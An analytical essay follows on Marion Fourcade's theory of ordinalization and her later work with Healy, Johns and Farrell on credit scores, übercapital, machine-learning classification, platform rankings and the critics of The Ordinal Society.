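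During the First World War, army psychologists tested about 1.7 million recruits. In 1923, the psychologist Carl Brigham used the results to rank European immigrants, with "Nordics" above "Alpines" and "Mediterraneans". Immigrant recruits scored higher the longer they had lived in the United States, which suggests that the tests partly measured familiarity with English and American life. Brigham concluded instead that the newer immigrants came from worse stock. He withdrew his conclusions in 1930, six years after Congress had sharply restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe.

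As with credit, a common test turned people's circumstances into individual traits, and the average scores then seemed to confirm the old categories. But race was the open subject of Brigham's book, not a phantom category. California's schools in the 1970s are a closer match. They used IQ tests that took no account of race to place children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded". Black children made up about a tenth of the state's pupils but a quarter of those classes. In 1979 a federal judge barred the schools from using the tests to place Black children there.

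### Categories inside the scores

Sociologists have more often worried that commensuration erases qualitative differences. For example, comfort in one hospital and survival in another become scores of 75 and 70 on the same scale. Georg Simmel wrote in 1903 that money hollows out the core of things by reducing them to how much they cost. Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens took up the question in an influential 1998 article.

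Fourcade argues that rankings can also create new categories. For example, when someone ranks hospitals and calls those above a cutoff "centers of excellence", patients and insurers start to treat them as a different kind of hospital. The same score can therefore hide differences in kind at one stage and create new ones at another. The new category doesn't restore the differences that the score hid, however, because patients can't learn from the label how comfortable a hospital is.

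In *Categories All the Way Down*, Fourcade and Healy describe a cycle in which people cut scores into classes, then use those classes as the starting point for new measurements. Every score also relies on categories, just as a count of marriages relies on a definition of marriage. VantageScore, for example, no longer counts medical bills, so an unpaid $500 bill can lower a borrower's credit score if it is owed to a phone company but not to a hospital.

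*U.S. News* bases its law school rankings partly on what deans, lawyers and judges think of each school, and the rankings in turn affect schools' reputations. Fourcade and Healy think that only schools of very high status can safely ignore the pressure from rankings. Their example is Harvard Law School, which announced in 2017 that it would accept a general graduate admissions test in place of the usual law test, to attract a more diverse range of applicants. But the University of Arizona's law school, which ranks well below Harvard, had done the same a year earlier.

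The cycle is easy to illustrate but hard to test, because Fourcade and Healy don't say what a score without categories in it would look like. It is most useful for tracing how errors carry over from one rating to the next. Before the 2008 financial crisis, lenders scored borrowers, banks bundled the loans and sold slices of the bundles, and agencies graded the slices. Banks then bundled some of those slices and had them graded again. To check whether a top-rated security was sound, an investor had to work back through each layer to the households that were supposed to be paying their mortgages. Fourcade and Healy draw on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who argued that market participants overlooked the dangers partly because they believed in these products and partly because they profited from them.

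## From scores as capital to scoring by machine learning

Before the 2008 crisis, a lender could look up a borrower's score in a table to find the interest rate. Fourcade ends "Ordinalization" with this link between rank and money. She argues that people who defend a category tend to call what it protects priceless, much as environmental groups called the delta smelt irreplaceable. Ranks, by contrast, convert easily into money because a seller can put a price on each step. Once people know that their own rank has a price, they learn to manage themselves as assets.

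The claim about categories has clear exceptions. The growers of Vosne-Romanée charge high prices for wines they sell partly as incomparable. Fourcade had already studied people pricing something supposedly priceless. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, economists asked American households what they would pay to prevent another such spill, and used the answers to value the damage at $2.8 billion. Prices can also come before ranks, as they did in the Médoc in 1855.

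Fourcade also foresees a single "ratable self" that combines a person's separate scores into one overall standing. The essay discusses scoring algorithms, behavioral data and algorithmic bias, but it appears never to use the term "machine learning", which refers to a computer deriving a rule for classifying or predicting from data instead of getting the rule from a programmer. Its main example, the credit score, came from a formula that analysts fitted to past loans and then left unchanged for years. This counts as machine learning on a broad definition, so the later work mainly adds systems that use far more data and keep updating.

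### Übercapital

The fuller account of scores as assets appeared online three months after the essay. Fourcade and Healy (2017), in *Seeing like a market*, start from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who used "capital" for advantages besides money, such as useful friends or familiarity with admired art. They add übercapital, the advantage a person draws from their positions in scoring and ranking systems. Someone with a strong credit report gets a cheaper loan, but may also get an apartment or a job, because landlords and employers treat the report as evidence of trustworthiness. The sociologist Akos Rona-Tas calls these uses outside lending "off-label". Such uses can affect the score itself, since an applicant who loses a job offer over a bad report will find it harder to pay bills.

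People without a record can run into trouble too. The sociologist Janet Vertesi tried to hide her pregnancy from data collectors by paying cash and asking relatives not to mention it on Facebook. When her husband tried to buy $500 of Amazon gift cards with cash, to pay for a stroller, the store told him it had to report such purchases to the authorities. Fourcade and Healy contrast this with the well-placed customer, whose card carries a good reputation everywhere. But their own experience suggests that the reputation isn't always accepted. One of them had a card refused at a gas station in a poor part of Oakland, and a few minutes later it worked in Berkeley.

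A person can be worth money to a company without having much übercapital. Firms pay well for lists of people with gambling problems, who may have very little of it. A low rank can therefore be as easy to turn into money as a high one, but somebody else gets the money. This complicates the essay's picture of people managing themselves as assets, although many do try. In lending circles, for example, friends and neighbors lend to each other through an organization that reports their payments to credit bureaus, so an old way of saving produces a credit history.

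Fourcade and Healy are also more cautious than the essay about a single overall standing. They say that übercapital exists mainly as a potential and "does not boil down to a single measure". Their alternative name for it, "eigencapital", comes from the eigenvectors that analysts use to compress many measurements into a few. The mathematics gives some idea of when one number would be enough. Suppose everyone has k scores, adjusted to have the same spread, and every pair of scores has the same positive correlation r. The best single summary then captures this share of the total variation:

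(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If ten scores all have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, a single summary score captures 64 percent of their variation. If the correlation is 0.1, it captures 19 percent, and an analyst who kept only the summary would lose most of the information. So a researcher could test for a ratable self by checking how closely people's credit, driving, health and social media scores agree, though Fourcade and Healy give no figures for this.

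### Ladders and links

Machine learning became the main subject in *Loops, ladders and links* (2020), which Fourcade wrote with the legal scholar Fleur Johns. They argue that people and learning systems shape each other. Engineers need a constant supply of data, so they design feeds and notifications that keep people searching and posting. People get used to searching for everything, including signs of how they are doing, and this produces more data for the systems to learn from.

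Fourcade and Johns borrow the essay's distinction between ordinal and nominal judgments. They call the rankings that these systems produce "ladders" and the groupings "links." They leave out cardinal judgment, which is odd because their article often discusses likes and follower counts.

Their account of ladders starts from the fact that simply being on a platform gives people little advantage once nearly everyone has joined. Their advantage then depends on how well they do by its rules. Someone who seldom posts on Instagram soon becomes less visible to friends. Uber warned passengers on its Egyptian website that their own rating might fall if they never rated their drivers. People spend more time keeping up, and those who can afford it start paying. Tinder, the dating app, sold $1.99 "boosts" that moved a profile near the top of potential matches' queues for half an hour, and wealthier users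 of social media could hire someone to run their profiles.

In these cases people use money to gain rank, while the essay mostly discussed how rank brings in money. If both happen, people who start out rich can buy a position that then earns them more. Fourcade and Johns also expect older inequalities of race and gender to reappear in the rankings. They cite an experiment in which people judged attractive Twitter users more trustworthy and Black users less trustworthy. The experiment tested human raters, but a system that learns from human reactions could easily pick up the same bias.

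Tinder is their best case of a company changing from one kind of judgment to the other. It used to give each user a desirability score that depended on who had liked them and on how desirable those people were. The score took its nickname, "Elo", from chess ratings. In chess, a player rated A who meets an opponent rated B has an expected result of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

and gains K(1 − E) points for a win, where K is often 32. If Tinder had counted a like as a win under this formula, a user rated 1400 would have gained 29 points from a like by someone rated 1800, but only 3 from someone rated 1000. In 2019 Tinder said that it no longer used such a score. Fourcade and Johns report that it now relied more on matching people with similar tastes, and they suggest that it wanted to soften the sting of rejection. But the app still has to show one profile before another, and a customer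 can't pay to move up a queue that has no order. The nominal system still ends in a ranking.

### Classifying and allocating at once

Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, compare machine learning with two older institutions, bureaucracy and the market. It sorts people and things into categories as a bureaucracy does, and it distributes opportunities and adjusts to what people do as a market does. Netflix, for example, places each viewer in one of more than 2,000 "microcommunities" and uses the placement to choose which films to offer. The viewer's choices then change the placement and could in principle lead to a new category, whereas a tax office doesn't redraw its brackets when one family's spending changes.

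The comparison with markets is looser. A farmer who sees the price of wheat fall can plant barley instead, but a Netflix viewer gets no comparable signal. Companies also choose what to optimize their systems for. Farrell and Fourcade note that social media firms want people to keep scrolling, while Amazon cares more about getting them to buy.

This work most changes the theory's account of looping. Hacking's loops require that people, or those around them, know which category they are in. Farrell and Fourcade argue that learning systems increasingly complete the loop without that knowledge, by assigning people to categories, recording how they respond and reassigning them. Such categories could multiply without gaining social force, because members of a microcommunity with no public name have nothing to organize around.

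Farrell and Fourcade use American credit to show how classification became harder to see. Anyone could find on a map the Black neighborhoods that lenders had marked as too risky. A credit score is individual and abstract, and lenders using machine learning can draw on signals as weak as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. But federal law has required American lenders since the 1970s to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. The argument works better for social media feeds, where people seldom find out why they saw one post and missed another.

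### Does a learned score still rank people?

Whether a learned score is an ordinal judgment in the 2016 essay's sense depends on what counts as its stable criterion. A lender's goal of predicting who will default within two years can stay the same while the computer's rule for predicting it changes with each round of new data. After an update, two applicants may swap places although neither has done anything, just as the two hospitals did when the weights changed, except that here nobody has decided that battery level should matter more. The lender is still ranking people by their risk of default, so the score fits the definition.

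It holds less well for a social media feed, because engineers can change the goal too. If they reward comments one month and viewing time the next, a higher position no longer means the same thing. Users who notice that their posts have dropped can't tell whether they have done worse or the company has changed the goal. This weakens the belief that anyone can rise by working harder, which Fourcade saw as one of the attractions of rankings. People may keep working anyway. Fourcade and Johns describe an industry of analytics apps for users trying to work out what a platform rewards.

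Machine learning systems can also sort people without ranking them. Christopher Wylie, who worked for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, described finding people who donated to anti-gay churches and also shopped at organic food stores, a combination pollsters had no name for. Wylie said the team searched consumer data for people with both traits. An ordinary database can do that, although Fourcade and Johns present it as something machine learning made possible.

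Fourcade and Johns match ordinal systems with methods that estimate probabilities, and nominal systems with methods that look for similar cases. But spam filters often estimate probabilities in order to sort mail into two kinds. In a footnote, Fourcade and Johns also suggest that clustering, in which a computer groups similar cases without labels, is an ordinal scheme that somebody then cuts into classes, because it measures how far apart the cases are. But measuring the distance between cases does not rank them. Suppose three people listen to zero, one and nine hours of jazz a week. A clustering program asked for two groups will put the first two people together because the gap between them is small. It uses the size of the gaps, which is cardinal information, and does not treat any amount of listening as better than another. If this counts as ordinal, almost any use of numbers does. Keeping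 all three of the original types would have avoided the problem.

### Citizenship by score

Fourcade described the political consequences in "Ordinal Citizenship" (2021), arguing that inclusion in a society increasingly depends on measured merit. In her reply to commentators, she adds that merit itself increasingly depends on market worth. Several countries now expect new citizens to have valuable skills, bring money to invest, pay high fees or stay off public welfare.

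The commentator Christian Joppke thought that these rules had more to do with states' openness to the world than with digital technology. Fourcade answered that digitization is one of the main channels through which such global forces work. Her own example of Canada counts against this answer, since its officials were already awarding points to immigrants in 1967. Governments can also sell citizenship to investors without a scoring system.

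Fourcade is more persuasive on what scores do to people's sense of equality. Another commentator, Fabien Accominotti, argued that scores matter less for what they measure than for leading people to see everyone as comparable, and therefore as higher or lower. Fourcade agrees, and asks how people can still believe in equality or support each other if every outcome looks deserved. Her "faint hope" is for universal public services, which people receive because they belong to a nominal category, citizens, and not because of where they rank on a scale of achievement.

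### *The Ordinal Society* and its critics

In *The Ordinal Society* (2024), Fourcade and Healy treat ranking as a principle of social order. Chorev (2025), in *Symposium on The Ordinal Society*, recounts their argument that companies at first collected data almost by accident and then searched rather desperately for a way to make money from it. Most people handed the data over willingly in return for free services. Fourcade and Healy see the move to advertising as the turning point. In their view, scoring has since become the first and most legitimate way for firms and governments to decide who gets what.

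The book attributes the spread of rankings to advertising, smartphones and venture capital, whereas "Ordinalization" attributes it to liberal democracies' desire to treat people equally. The book's two main cases are the United States and China, which is not a liberal democracy. If both countries are ordinal societies, liberal ideals can't be a necessary cause.

Chorev, a sociologist at Brown University, asks why anyone would build one overall ranking of people. A credit card company and a university want to know different things, and detailed data should make it easier for each to design its own measure. In *Keeping score*, their reply in the same symposium, Fourcade and Healy say that they never predicted a single explicit scale for everyone, and that a credit score represents eigencapital about as poorly as one diploma represents a person's culture. This answers Chorev, but it makes the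 ratable self a much less distinctive prediction. If eigencapital is any advantage from any digital record, it is hard to imagine evidence against it.

Chorev also asks how one kind of capital turns into another, for instance when an influencer's popularity becomes income. Fourcade and Healy reply that online standing converts into money more readily than Bourdieu's forms of capital because it is already a number. A number helps a buyer compare two influencers, but it doesn't determine the price, since two accounts with a million followers each can earn very different amounts.

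Greta Krippner, a sociologist at the University of Michigan, raises the most serious objection to the theory of ordinalization. Insurers have talked for years about pricing each driver by how they brake and corner, yet they still rely largely on categories such as age, gender and marital status. Krippner suspects that nominal and ordinal systems are hard to combine, and that ranking can't extend to some areas. Fourcade and Healy answer that the law has let insurers keep their old categories, that the industry is catching up, and that categories with prices attached are no different in principle from individual scores.

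They are right about the arithmetic. If an insurer charges $1,000, adds $400 for drivers under 25 and takes off $100 for married ones, a single 22-year-old pays $1,400 and a married 40-year-old pays $900. These totals rank customers just as a score would. But a 22-year-old can't change her age, though she can brake more gently. "Ordinalization" explained the appeal of rankings partly by this difference between what people can and can't change, so Fourcade can't treat it as a detail. She and Healy take the argument further in *The Duality of Categories and Attributes*, part of a later exchange with Krippner and the sociologist Dan Hirschman.

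Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra, of the University of California San Diego, asks where the ordinal society exists. Mexico and Brazil have plenty of smartphones and credit scores, but he sees no direct equivalent in either country to Credit Karma, an American service that helps people track and manage their credit. Brazil may be a poor example, since the credit bureau Serasa lets people check their scores free and offers them loans. Fourcade and Healy accept that countries differ and say one book couldn't cover the variation. They add that some poorer countries are adopting scoring through politics and public benefits more than through advertising.

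Four further reviews, in the *Journal of Cultural Economy*, raised the question of resistance. Fourcade and Healy (2025), in *Tales of light and darkness*, agree that collective action is needed but say it is hard to organize, because people often find these systems irresistible and because the systems are decentralized and steer behavior directly rather than through persuasion.

The first reason is plausible for maps and social media, less so for a credit check that a landlord demands. The second is hard to reconcile with the earlier work. The Instagram users whom Fourcade and Johns describe worry about their standing, study the rules and pay for help, so the ranking affects them through what they think and want. Direct steering can also have little effect. In an experiment that Facebook published in 2014, researchers changed the emotional tone of people's feeds to see whether their moods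 would change. The effect was very small, and the study provoked a public backlash.

The reviewers also worried about who controls these systems. Migozzi (2025) titled one review *From the subprime to the premium, from California to fascism?* Fourcade and Healy agree that rich men who can manipulate the systems and mobilize large numbers of followers may make personal, authoritarian rule easier, though such men still have to persuade people to follow them.
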